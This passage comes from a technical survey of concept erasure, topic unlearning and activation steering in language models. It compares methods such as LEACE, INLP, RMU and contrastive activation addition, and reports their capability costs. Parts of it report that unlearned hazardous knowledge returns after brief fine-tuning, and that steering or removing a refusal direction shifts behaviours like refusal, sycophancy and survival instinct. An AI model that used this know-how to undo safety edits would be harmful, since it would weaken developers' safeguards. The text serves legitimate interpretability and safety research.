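so its standard deviation is about 1.44. The best cutoff is then 0.42 standard deviations from each mean, and a classifier that uses t is still 66% accurate. INLP therefore removes t as well, and nothing is left.

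| Edit | Dimensions left | Best accuracy on honesty | Share of the variance in x2 that is still linearly predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 89.4% | 100% |
| LEACE | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| INLP, first round | 1 | 66% | 76% |
| INLP, second round | 0 | 50% | 0% |

The linear-erasure condition explains the failure. A projection hides the attribute only if δ, which here points along x1, lies in the span of the directions it removes. The classifier's direction is tilted away from x1 because the classifier uses x2 to cancel noise. INLP therefore has to remove a second direction as well, and together the two directions span the whole two-dimensional space.

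Each round removes only one of a real activation's hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but there can be many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 on a set of word embeddings, after which a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased words from female-biased ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender. The later theorem suggests another explanation, at least for what linear classifiers can detect. The gender label had three values (male, female and neutral), so removing two well-chosen directions would have been enough on the data used for fitting.

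*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the difference in means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well. It also disturbed other words less, since randomly chosen words kept more of their nearest neighbors. But INLP did better on one bias test, which the paper leaves as an open question. In the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. Even after INLP, a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

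Repeated projection also shrinks the activations, eventually to zero. *Shielded Representations* (2023) avoids this by training a neural network as the classifier and moving each activation according to the network's gradient at that activation. Because the direction varies between activations, the method doesn't delete any direction from the whole dataset.

### Why a good classifier can still target the wrong features

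In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that INLP can go wrong even when the attribute is easy to read without help from other features. They assume that the attribute has its own coordinates, which separate the two classes perfectly, and that the features for some other task have separate coordinates. A classifier for the attribute may still use the task's features.

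The reason is geometric. They study max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. (Logistic regression, trained for long enough on separable data, approaches the same solution.) Suppose the first coordinate encodes the attribute and the second the task:

- positive class: (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- negative class: (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

The first coordinate alone classifies every point correctly, and the second is uncorrelated with the class. But a max-margin classifier weights both coordinates equally, because that puts every point 1.41 from the boundary, while using only the first coordinate leaves some points at a distance of 1. INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), which moves the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the same place. Those two points had opposite task values, and no later step can distinguish them. LEACE would have subtracted along the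 difference in means, (4, 0), and left the task coordinate intact.

Kumar and colleagues trained task classifiers on data in which the attribute never varied. The classifiers had no reason to use the attribute, so erasing it should not have harmed them. On synthetic sentences, the task was to detect a number word and the unwanted attribute was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced the task classifier to chance, and did so faster when the task and attribute labels agreed more often. On MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, the attribute was the presence of negation words. Erasing it also reduced the classifier to chance unless the task and attribute labels were uncorrelated. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%.

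Stopping INLP early isn't a safe remedy. When the labels agreed on 80% of the synthetic sentences, the classifier relied on sentence length more than it had before the edit by the time task accuracy began to drop, because the projections had mixed the two kinds of feature. The task classifier stayed frozen, so the drop in accuracy could partly reflect task features that had moved rather than vanished. However, the theorem predicts that INLP will destroy task features if it runs for enough rounds.

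If a model gets worse at a task after a concept is erased with INLP, that doesn't prove the model was using the concept, although researchers have often inferred this. Kumar and colleagues produced the same drop in performance in classifiers that weren't using the erased concept.

*LEACE* cites this criticism of INLP as a reason to prefer its own method. Kumar and colleagues had conjectured that any method based on probing classifiers would fail in similar ways, but LEACE doesn't train a classifier. Like INLP, it measures activations along a tilted direction, but this is harmless if the task's features have the same average in both classes, because LEACE subtracts along δ. If the averages differ, δ itself contains some of the task's features.

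### Knowledge that is correlated with the attribute

Suppose that 80% of the honest examples and 30% of the dishonest ones are about Canberra, and the rest are about Vienna. Take a linear score that averages 1 on Canberra and 0 on Vienna, whether or not the example is honest. Its average is 0.8 over the honest examples and 0.3 over the dishonest ones. Linear erasure requires every linear score to have the same average in both classes, so this score must change. It must either have the same average for both cities or begin to depend on honesty among examples about the same city.

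He and colleagues prove this for any two yes/no labels that are associated. They also work out how much is lost in a simple case where the score still separates the cities equally well within the honest and dishonest classes, but erasure lowers the honest scores by 0.5 relative to the dishonest ones. An honest Canberra example then scores higher than a dishonest Vienna example by only half as much as before. A dishonest Canberra example scores higher than an honest Vienna one by one and a half times as much as before, but pairs of this second kind are rarer.

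The usual measure for this is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If the scores are normally distributed, the cities are two standard deviations apart, and honest and dishonest examples are equally common, the formula in He and colleagues predicts that erasing honesty lowers the AUROC for the city from 0.92 to 0.83. They tested the formula on image models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes, and the predicted losses tracked the measured ones.

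Despite this loss, the erased attribute remains readable among examples about the same city. He and colleagues therefore propose a variant of LEACE that removes the attribute's linear signal only within each task group, using at most two dimensions. This variant doesn't force the task score to shift, though it can still erase task information that lies in the removed directions. The attribute also remains guessable to the extent that the task label predicts it. Knowing that a prompt is about Canberra would still suggest that it is honest, so the variant doesn't hide honesty completely.

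### Protecting a task that someone has named

SPLINCE, from Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keeps the goal of complete linear erasure and adds a second constraint. If Σ(x, z) is the covariance of the activations with the unwanted attribute and Σ(x, y) their covariance with a task label, the projection P must satisfy

P Σ(x, z) = 0 and P Σ(x, y) = Σ(x, y)

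Among the projections that erase the attribute and preserve the task covariance, SPLINCE chooses the one that changes the activations least. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving only the size of the task covariance would be a weaker requirement. The covariance's direction could then change, and a later layer that reads a fixed direction could lose the signal.

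Suppose x2 in the two-coordinate example is also correlated with honesty, with class means of ±0.5. Then δ = (2, 1). Up to scaling, 2·x2 − x1 is the only readout with equal class means, so any edit that removes just δ keeps only that quantity. It linearly predicts 60% of the variance in x2, whereas LEACE kept 100% in the original example. About half of the loss comes from the gap between the class means of x2, which linear erasure always has to remove.

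LEACE sets the second coordinate to 0.54 times this readout. SPLINCE, configured to preserve x2, sets it to 0.89 times the same readout, which restores the original covariance. So SPLINCE makes the surviving signal larger but doesn't recover any information. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, linear classifiers retrained on their outputs without regularization make identical predictions. The choice between SPLINCE and LEACE matters when retraining uses regularization or when there is no retraining, as is usual when editing the activations of a finished language model.

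SPLINCE keeps a stronger signal than LEACE but changes the activations more. In this example, the mean squared change is 4.1, compared with 2.5 for LEACE, and the difference affects later layers that use something other than x2. The closer the task's direction is to the attribute's, the more SPLINCE has to amplify what is left. If the two directions coincide, the constraints contradict each other and no solution exists.

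SPLINCE also requires someone to name the task in advance and supply labeled examples of it. The label can be a vector, so it can cover several tasks, but each task adds a constraint, and the method doesn't guarantee that it will preserve knowledge outside the listed tasks. The list is short for an edit meant to hide gender from a program that sorts biographies by profession, but a general-purpose language model has no such list.

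### The minimum cost of perfect erasure

So far, erasure has meant hiding an attribute from linear classifiers. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much can survive when no reader of any kind can recover it. Let X be the original activation, X′ the erased one and Y the attribute. Perfect erasure means that X′ and Y share no mutual information. The paper shows that in this case

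I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the label is known. The eraser sees only X, so X′ can't reveal anything about Y that X doesn't. The information that X′ carries about X is therefore the same as the information it carries about X and Y together. This total splits into what it reveals about Y, which is zero, and what it reveals about X given Y, which can't exceed H(X | Y).

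The required loss is therefore at least H(X) − H(X | Y), the information the activation contained about the attribute. For a yes/no attribute, this is never more than one bit, however large the activation. The same reasoning applies to any particular fact. In the Canberra example, knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the city from 0.99 bits to 0.80, so perfectly erasing honesty must destroy at least 0.19 bits of information about the city. If honesty and the city were independent, this minimum would be zero.

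To study when an eraser can reach the bound, the paper assumes that there are finitely many possible activations, that they outnumber the classes, and that each occurs in only one class. It then considers the case where every class has the same list of activation probabilities, possibly in a different order. Suppose there are four equally likely activations: honest about Canberra, honest about Vienna, dishonest about Canberra and dishonest about Vienna. An eraser can merge the two Canberra activations into one output and the two Vienna activations into another. This removes the information about honesty, keeps one of the two bits and meets the bound.

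An eraser that can make random choices and use extra outputs can reach the bound even when the classes have different probabilities, although the paper says such classes can't reach it. Suppose the honest class has two activations with probability 0.5 each, and the dishonest class has two with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The eraser can use three outputs that occur with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in both classes. In the honest class, it always sends one activation to the first output and randomly splits the other between the second and third. In the dishonest class, it randomly splits the common activation between the first and second outputs and always sends the rare one to the third. The output contains no information about the class, but the output and the class together identify the original activation, so the eraser meets the bound.

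The bound counts bits regardless of what they mean. In the four-activation example, the eraser could instead merge "honest about Canberra" with "dishonest about Vienna," and merge the other two. It would still keep one bit and hide honesty perfectly, but its output would contain no information about the city. An eraser can therefore be optimal by this measure and still destroy information that someone cares about.

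Practical methods deal with this by rewarding the preservation of particular information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a sequence of networks that gradually reduce the statistical dependence between activations and an attribute, including nonlinear dependence. The training objective also rewards the new activations for staying dependent on a task label, if there is one, and on the original activations. They reward dependence on the original activations even when they have a task label, because the optimizer tends to discard weak signals, and a signal only faintly related to the label may be easier to detect in the original activations.

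## What have erasure experiments measured?

In theory, a yes/no attribute can be hidden with very little loss. Hiding it from linear classifiers removes one dimension of the representation, and hiding it from every possible classifier removes at most one bit of information. Experiments on real models often find much larger losses, partly because they measure two effects at once. A model may do worse because its task required the erased attribute, which is the intended effect of erasure, or because the edit also damaged something else. Only the second effect is collateral loss, and isolating it requires a suitable control.

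### Removing part of speech from every layer

Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduced in 2023, applies the LEACE edit at every layer to remove whatever later layers rebuild. It works from the first layer to the last, fitting and applying each edit after the earlier layers' edits have changed the activations.

The experiments removed part-of-speech information from seven language models. A control removed the same number of dimensions from each layer, but in random directions. A second comparison used spectral attribute removal (SAL), an older method that also hides the attribute from every linear classifier but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. The table gives each model's prediction error on ordinary text in bits per byte, the logarithm of perplexity computed per byte instead of per token. The last column gives the error of a predictor that ignores context and uses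 only each token's frequency.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
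| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

For LLaMA 7B, removing random directions made no measurable difference, while LEACE raised the error from 0.69 to 1.73. If a token averages four bytes, the model's uncertainty rose from the equivalent of choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 120.

This loss is severe, but it may not be collateral damage. To predict the word after "a very," a model has to use the fact that an adjective is likely. Even an edit that removed only part-of-speech information would therefore make prediction worse. Since removing random directions did little harm, the paper concludes that these models rely heavily on part of speech.

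The random control is weak, though, because 17 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space carry, on average, only 0.4% of the variance in the activations. The directions that separate nouns from verbs probably carry far more, and erasing them also removes whatever else the model stores there.

SAL provides a better measure of collateral loss. SAL and LEACE both hide part of speech from every linear classifier, so the loss of that information can't easily explain why SAL does so much more harm. In LLaMA 7B, SAL's effect exceeds LEACE's by 1.51 bits per byte, which is more than LEACE's entire effect. Someone who had used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

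LEACE also caused some collateral loss, at least in the Pythia models. After scrubbing, three of the four predicted text worse than the predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still have matched that predictor by assigning each token a probability equal to its usual frequency. Something else must therefore have caused at least 0.9 bits per byte of the damage in Pythia 6.9B. The edited activations may have been unlike any that the later layers received in training.

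### Testing abilities that don't need the attribute

A more direct test measures an ability that shouldn't depend on the erased attribute. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, did this using a small English-to-Japanese translation model with three encoder and three decoder layers. They trained it on 80,000 artificial sentences in which phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, then tested it on sentences in which such phrases modified indirect objects. The model translated 47% of these correctly. A subnetwork, made by keeping only the weights most useful for this test, translated 91% correctly.

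Kumon and Yanaka then removed syntactic information from every layer. Removing the information about where phrases begin and end reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero. Translating single words doesn't require syntax, so as a check they used a linear classifier to translate the content words from the encoder's final activations. They counted a sentence as correct only if every content word was right.

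In the full model, this score fell from 90.1% to 88.8% after they removed phrase boundaries, and to 90.0% after they removed grammatical relations between words. The largest drop was from 88.0% to 81.2%, in a subnetwork selected for a different sentence pattern. The scores are averages of three training runs that varied by several points, so even that drop could be partly noise. The check shows that word meanings were still readable after scrubbing, but not whether the decoder could still use them. The model's vocabulary also had fewer than 800 content words and names.

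Erasure can also improve performance when the erased attribute interferes with the task. An embedding model turns a document into one vector, and a search engine can compare these vectors to find similar documents. Fan, Sachan and colleagues observed in *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) that the vectors often reflect a document's source or language more than its subject. They used LEACE to erase the source or the language from the vectors of ten embedding models, then searched for a second document about the same court case.

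After information about language was erased, one model ranked the matching Italian or German summary of a Swiss case first in 83% of searches, up from 18%. Erasing information about source raised another model's success rate at matching US Supreme Court summaries from Wikipedia and the legal site Oyez from 40% to 75%.

Fan and colleagues tested for collateral loss on five legal and three news search tasks from a standard benchmark, using edits fitted to either bills and newspapers or court summaries. Scores have a maximum of 1 and are higher when relevant documents rank near the top. Across two embedding models, no score fell by more than 0.009, and one rose by 0.021. Each edit removed a single dimension because there were only two sources to hide.

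They also tried removing the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most. This also removes a single dimension, and for several models it matched court cases about as well as LEACE. But it badly damaged performance on the unrelated legal tasks. One model's score on a task about corporate lobbying fell from 0.864 to 0.012, whereas LEACE kept it within 0.001 of the original.

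The contrast suggests that the choice of direction can matter more than the number of directions. But the size of the collapse is hard to explain, since 383 of the model's 384 dimensions remained. Fan and colleagues don't identify a mechanism, and a fault in how the baseline handled new data might produce the same result. The LEACE result is more believable, but the edited vectors are final outputs that a search engine compares directly, so it doesn't test whether later layers would still work on edited vectors.

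### Hiding an attribute from nonlinear classifiers

All of these experiments used linear erasure, which leaves any attribute information that isn't in the class averages. Density matching, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), has the stricter goal of finding a projection that makes the entire distribution of activations, including its spread and shape, the same in every class. It adjusts the projection to minimize a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. The experimenter chooses in advance how many dimensions to keep. A two-stage version first removes the linear signal with a variant of LEACE.

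Saillenfest and Lemberger's main test used 399,423 short biographies labeled by gender and by one of 28 occupations. BERT turned each biography into a 768-dimensional vector. After erasing gender from the vectors, they trained new neural classifiers to predict gender and occupation from what was left.

| Edit | Dimensions kept | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
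| Two-stage density matching | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Two-stage density matching | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Density matching alone | 10 | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| Chance | – | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Keeping 150 dimensions nearly hides gender but lowers accuracy on occupation by 14.5 points. The last step toward complete erasure, from 150 dimensions to 50, lowers accuracy on gender by a further 1.8 points and on occupation by a further 11.4.

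In a similar test on biographies, *LEACE* removed one dimension, and accuracy on occupation fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the occupation classifier raised it to 78.1%, so some of the information had moved instead of disappearing. The loss of accuracy was much smaller, but the guarantee was also weaker because it covers only linear classifiers.

Some loss is unavoidable because occupation correlates with gender in these biographies. But discarding 618 dimensions probably destroys far more information than the one bit that perfect erasure can require. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that a projection may have to remove a large subspace to hide an attribute that the model encodes nonlinearly.

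Using a neural network instead of a projection doesn't reliably solve this. On the biographies, two such methods left accuracy on occupation at only 55.6% and 51.4%, against 65.5% for the two-stage projection with 150 dimensions. The evidence on how well they hid gender was mixed. New classifiers predicted gender slightly more accurately after the networks' edits (58.8% and 56.4%, against 55.9%), but the networks did better on description length, a measure of how much effort a classifier needs to predict the attribute. The networks had a clearer advantage on tweets, where the attribute was whether the writer used African-American English and the task was to detect sentiment. Both networks reduced accuracy on dialect from 88.0% to 53.7%, while accuracy on sentiment only fell from 75.8% to 73.9%. The two-stage projection, keeping 15 dimensions, did worse on both, with accuracy of 57.2% on dialect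 and 70.2% on sentiment.

The tweets were an easier case in at least two ways. The dataset was balanced so that dialect and sentiment were uncorrelated, and the encoder that produced the vectors had been fine-tuned to detect sentiment, which presumably made sentiment prominent in the vectors.

### Unlearning a topic

Unlearning means training a model's weights to erase a whole topic. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU pushes the model's activations on the unwanted topic toward a random vector and penalizes any change in its activations on text covering knowledge it should keep. The paper's benchmark, WMDP, tests for hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security.

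Researchers usually check for collateral loss with MMLU. According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), RMU can lower scores on hazardous biology without greatly lowering MMLU scores. To measure what knowledge remained after its own biology unlearning, the paper used questions on history, geography, human aging and computer science. A model could lose most of its knowledge of ordinary microbiology and still do well on these questions.

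Averaging MMLU over its 57 subjects can also hide a large loss in a few of them. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. Accuracy on questions about hazardous computer security fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. If every subject counts equally, the MMLU drop could come from a slight loss in every subject, or from a loss of about 24 points in two closely related subjects and none in the other 55.

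*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) focuses on MMLU topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Both models tested scored lower on the hazardous questions and slightly higher on MMLU with the paper's method, which uses a null-space projection, than with RMU.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) report the most informative measurements in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*. They erased 18 topics, including Harry Potter, World War II and cannabis, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time. They wrote questions about each topic and about neighboring ones, such as other fantasy novels for Harry Potter, and asked every question in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

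They compared RMU with two other methods. CRISP identifies features that are active mainly on the unwanted topic and trains the model to suppress them. SNMF finds directions related to the topic and removes them from the weights of the MLP modules, without further training. Their own contribution, EMBER, removes the topic from the starting vectors of a few dozen to about 170 tokens, and can be combined with any of the others. These are the average accuracies for Llama, in percent:

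| Method | Erased topic, open-ended | Similar topics, multiple choice | Similar topics, open-ended | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 92.4 | 79.3 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 4.2 | 78.0 | 44.9 | 62.2 |
| CRISP | 4.8 | 76.6 | 43.4 | 59.3 |
| SNMF | 10.7 | 75.1 | 53.2 | 58.7 |
| RMU with EMBER | 8.1 | 81.6 | 56.4 | 62.0 |

RMU lowered MMLU scores by only 2.8 points, but it lowered accuracy on similar topics by 14.4 points in multiple choice and 34.4 in open-ended answers, more than half as much as on the erased topic. On Gemma, RMU lowered MMLU scores by 3.9 points and open-ended accuracy on similar topics by 35.9. SNMF also damaged similar topics badly, though it involves no training on retained text, so the problem isn't unique to training.

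The open-ended figures may overstate the damage a careful developer would have to accept. Suslik and colleagues chose each method's settings using multiple-choice results, including accuracy on similar topics. Settings chosen using open-ended answers might have preserved more knowledge. The multiple-choice losses, however, remained even though the settings were chosen partly to limit them.

The spillover probably occurred partly because the retained text was 300 sentences sampled from across Wikipedia. Few of them would have been about fantasy novels, so training on them would have done little to preserve the activations that fantasy novels share with Harry Potter. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes a related criticism, that RMU and similar methods disturb activations without regard to the features they encode, which matters most where wanted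 and unwanted knowledge overlap.

Adding EMBER to RMU recovered about a third of the open-ended performance lost on similar topics, though accuracy on the erased topic also rose from 4.2% to 8.1%. EMBER itself does damage mainly through words closely tied to the erased topic. After Suslik and colleagues used it with SNMF to erase Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic movie. In Gemma, the same combination erased Harry Potter but left knowledge of Prince Harry intact.

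The lost knowledge of similar topics may still be in the weights. Much of the knowledge of the erased topic evidently was still there. When Suslik and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the Llama model on a few paragraphs about the erased topic, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 23% to 70%, compared with 84% before unlearning. They didn't report a similar test for the neighboring topics. If knowledge of those topics can also be recovered this way, users would still see wrong answers, but a developer might be able to fix them with brief fine-tuning.

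Spillover also depends on the material being unlearned. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) unlearned one set of claims from a scientific paper and checked whether the model also forgot another set. The model forgot the other set for only some papers, and this pattern was consistent across six combinations of algorithm and claim set. The study therefore attributes the difference to the papers themselves.

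### What makes the loss larger?

The number of dimensions removed is one factor. Saillenfest and Lemberger provide the best evidence for this because they varied that number while keeping the method and data fixed. With two-stage density matching, accuracy on occupation was 72.7% when they kept 350 of BERT's 768 dimensions, 70.1% with 250, 65.5% with 150 and 54.1% with 50.

At the other extreme, Hernandez and Andreas removed three dimensions that distinguish forms of verbs, or four that distinguish forms of nouns, from BERT's last layer. Without the noun dimensions, BERT got worse at choosing between a singular and a plural subject, but its choice of verb form hardly changed. Removing the verb dimensions made its choice of verb form worse but hardly affected its choice of subject. BERT could also still tell where a noun belonged, as the probability it gave to nouns in the subject position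 fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. Removing a model's refusal direction, another small edit, has generally caused little change on broad benchmarks such as MMLU. But the principal-component result shows that removing even one dimension isn't guaranteed to have so little effect.

The damage also depends on how closely the other knowledge correlates with the erased attribute. Consistent with this, unlearning caused large losses on neighboring topics but small losses on MMLU as a whole. However, similar topics also share vocabulary and sentence patterns, and these experiments don't separate that overlap from statistical correlation. The theory gives a firmer reason to expect the effect, because linear erasure must change any score whose average differs between the classes.

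The number of layers treated also seems to matter. When *LEACE* erased part of speech from a single layer of BERT, predictions changed only mildly for edits up to layer 8, and accuracy dropped most at layer 11. This may be because the layers after an early edit can rebuild the missing information. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found larger effects in late layers. Erasing negation from BERT shrank the distance between paired sentences by 3% at layer 3 and by 10% at layer 11, while a random edit of the same size had almost no effect. Across negation, sentiment and entailment, the erasures passed 8 of 11 checks that their effects were specific to the erased attribute.

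These single-layer effects are far milder than the collapse after scrubbing every layer, but the two are hard to compare directly because the scrubbing experiments used different and mostly much larger models. Scrubbing more layers also removes more dimensions in total. If scrubbing removes 17 directions from each of LLaMA 7B's 32 layers, that makes 544 removals, and the directions may differ between layers.

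## How much capability does activation steering cost?

Unlike erasure, ordinary steering discards no information at the layer where it acts, so any damage to other capabilities must come from how later layers process the shifted activations. The measured damage ranges from no detectable change in MMLU scores to replies that never end. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in how strongly, where and on which tokens experimenters steered, and in what they tested afterward. With carefully chosen settings, steering often lowers scores on multiple-choice benchmarks by less than three points, but it harms multi-step arithmetic more.

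### Choosing a strength under a loss budget

Raj tested contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the difference-in-means direction to the residual stream, on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The seven behaviors were sycophancy (siding with the user's stated opinion), refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, myopic reward and coordination with other AI systems. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the behavior, and the score is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Steering each behavior up and down in four models makes 56 cases.

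Raj chooses steering settings and tests them in separate steps. For each behavior, Raj first picks the layer where steering changes the behavior score most, without looking at capability, then tries strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in each direction, where 1 is the average length of the seven behavior vectors. Raj measures how each strength changes accuracy on three protected benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). A strength is acceptable if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy stays within the loss budget on all three. Raj selects the acceptable strength with the largest effect on the behavior, or no steering if that does best, and keeps that setting fixed for the test.

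The frozen setting is then tested on new questions. It passes if the behavior still moves in the intended direction, with an interval that excludes zero, and all three benchmarks again stay within the allowed loss. If it fails, no other setting is chosen, because that would turn the final test into another round of tuning.

| Loss budget | Cases with a nonzero setting (of 56) | Settings that survived | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 cases |
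|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Raj reports survival as a share of the nonzero settings, which excludes the 32 cases where the one-point budget allowed no steering. If those cases are included, the number of usable settings more than quadruples when the budget grows from one point to three, then barely changes at larger budgets. In 40 of the 56 cases, CAA changed the behavior on fresh data while the plausible loss on each protected benchmark stayed within three points.

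At the one-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still moved the behavior when retested, but only 9 passed the benchmarks again. Some of the 15 that failed may have done little real harm, because the tests have too few questions to measure such small losses reliably. Picking the strongest acceptable setting also favors settings that scored well by chance on the first set of questions. There are too few settings per model to rank the models. Mistral, for example, passed the retest with 4 of its 5 settings at the one-point budget but only 8 of 14 at the three-point budget, where its share was the lowest of any model.

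Across the 109 distinct settings chosen at any budget, steering moved the behavior score by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the data used for selection and almost as much, 12.4, on new data. This is a moderate shift, and stronger control would probably reduce capability more. But Raj fixed the layer before measuring capability, so steering at another layer might have achieved the same effect with less capability loss.

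To test whether any disturbance of the same size would change the behavior as much as CAA did, Raj compared each setting with 20 random vectors of the same length and with 20 vectors built from the same examples after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels. In a stricter comparison, Raj scaled random vectors until they disrupted the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as CAA did. In every model, the average effect of each kind of control on the behavior was between −1.1 and 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.1 to 16.8 for CAA.

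So the behavioral effect depends on the learned direction. These controls don't show whether the capability loss does too, because they compare effects on behavior. A random vector might lower the MMLU score just as much.

### Abilities outside the budget

Raj also ran two tests not used to choose the settings. Under the three-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K word problems fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%.

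Steering seems likely to reduce GSM8K accuracy on average, but the exact size of the loss is uncertain. With 64 questions, a 10-point loss is six or seven answers, and only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a decrease whose interval excluded zero. The average is stronger evidence than any one condition, but weaker than 56 independent tests would be, because the conditions share their questions and only four unsteered baselines.

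One early mistake can spoil a GSM8K answer, so slight damage at each step adds up. Suppose a problem takes five steps and steering lowers the chance of getting each one right from 97% to 95%. The chance of getting all five right then falls from 86% to 77%. Steering also acts on every token of a written solution, so it has many chances to cause a mistake.

The losses in text prediction and on GSM8K both grew with the strength of the edit, which Raj measures as the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation. The rank correlation with strength was 0.82 for text prediction and 0.57 for GSM8K.

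Steering caused a different kind of failure in free text. Raj steered each model on 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviors and allowed up to 4,096 tokens per reply. Llama 3.1 did not finish 7 of its 24 replies when steered away from refusal, and 5 when steered toward hallucination. The other models had no such failures. Both Llama settings had qualified under the three-point budget, so the multiple-choice check did not detect a problem that any user would notice.

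The effect of steering on the behavior didn't always transfer to free text either. Sycophancy changed as intended, with a language model judge giving average scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, of 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. But the hallucination score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so someone using the vector to make replies more accurate might have made them slightly less accurate.

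### Is prompting cheaper?

A loss of capability is easier to accept if no other method achieves the same effect with a smaller loss. The obvious alternative to steering is to ask for the behavior in the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 activation methods with two forms of prompting and two of fine-tuning. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, used Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

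The task was to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions, and most methods were tested on 500 concepts. As in *AXBENCH*, a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept. The main prompting baseline put a short instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's question.

To measure side effects, Yang and colleagues combine eleven scores. Two are the judge's grades for fluency and for relevance to the question. Five come from benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, SuperGLUE (language understanding), the easiest level of the MATH problems, and IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys exact instructions. Two more measure social bias. The last two are how often harmful requests succeed and how often the model refuses harmless ones. For each score they compute

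degradation = (unsteered score − steered score) / range of the scale

and reverse the sign where a lower score is better. The composite is the plain average of the eleven results. For example, if a method lowers fluency from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, that counts as 0.2. If it also lowers MMLU by 5 points and changes nothing else, the composite is (0.2 + 0.05) / 11, or about 0.02.

A composite loss of 0.12 is therefore large. It could mean a loss of 12% of the scale on every measure, or much larger losses on a few. A-PSR, one of the strongest activation methods, caused this loss on the larger model while raising concept expression by 1.30 points. On the smaller model, it raised expression by 1.20 points with a composite loss of 0.11.

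No activation method, at any strength, both expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline and had a lower composite. To check whether this result depended on weighting all eleven scores equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. When every possible weighting was equally likely, the result held in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger. When they drew weights that put most of the emphasis on a few scores, the figures fell to 89% and 92%.

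This result doesn't show that prompting is better overall. A-PSR, an activation method, expresses the concept more strongly than prompting but reduces capability more, and weaker steering settings might have smaller side effects. Some methods also beat prompting on individual benchmarks. Someone who wants more of the concept can increase the strength of a steering vector, but a prompt has no equivalent setting.

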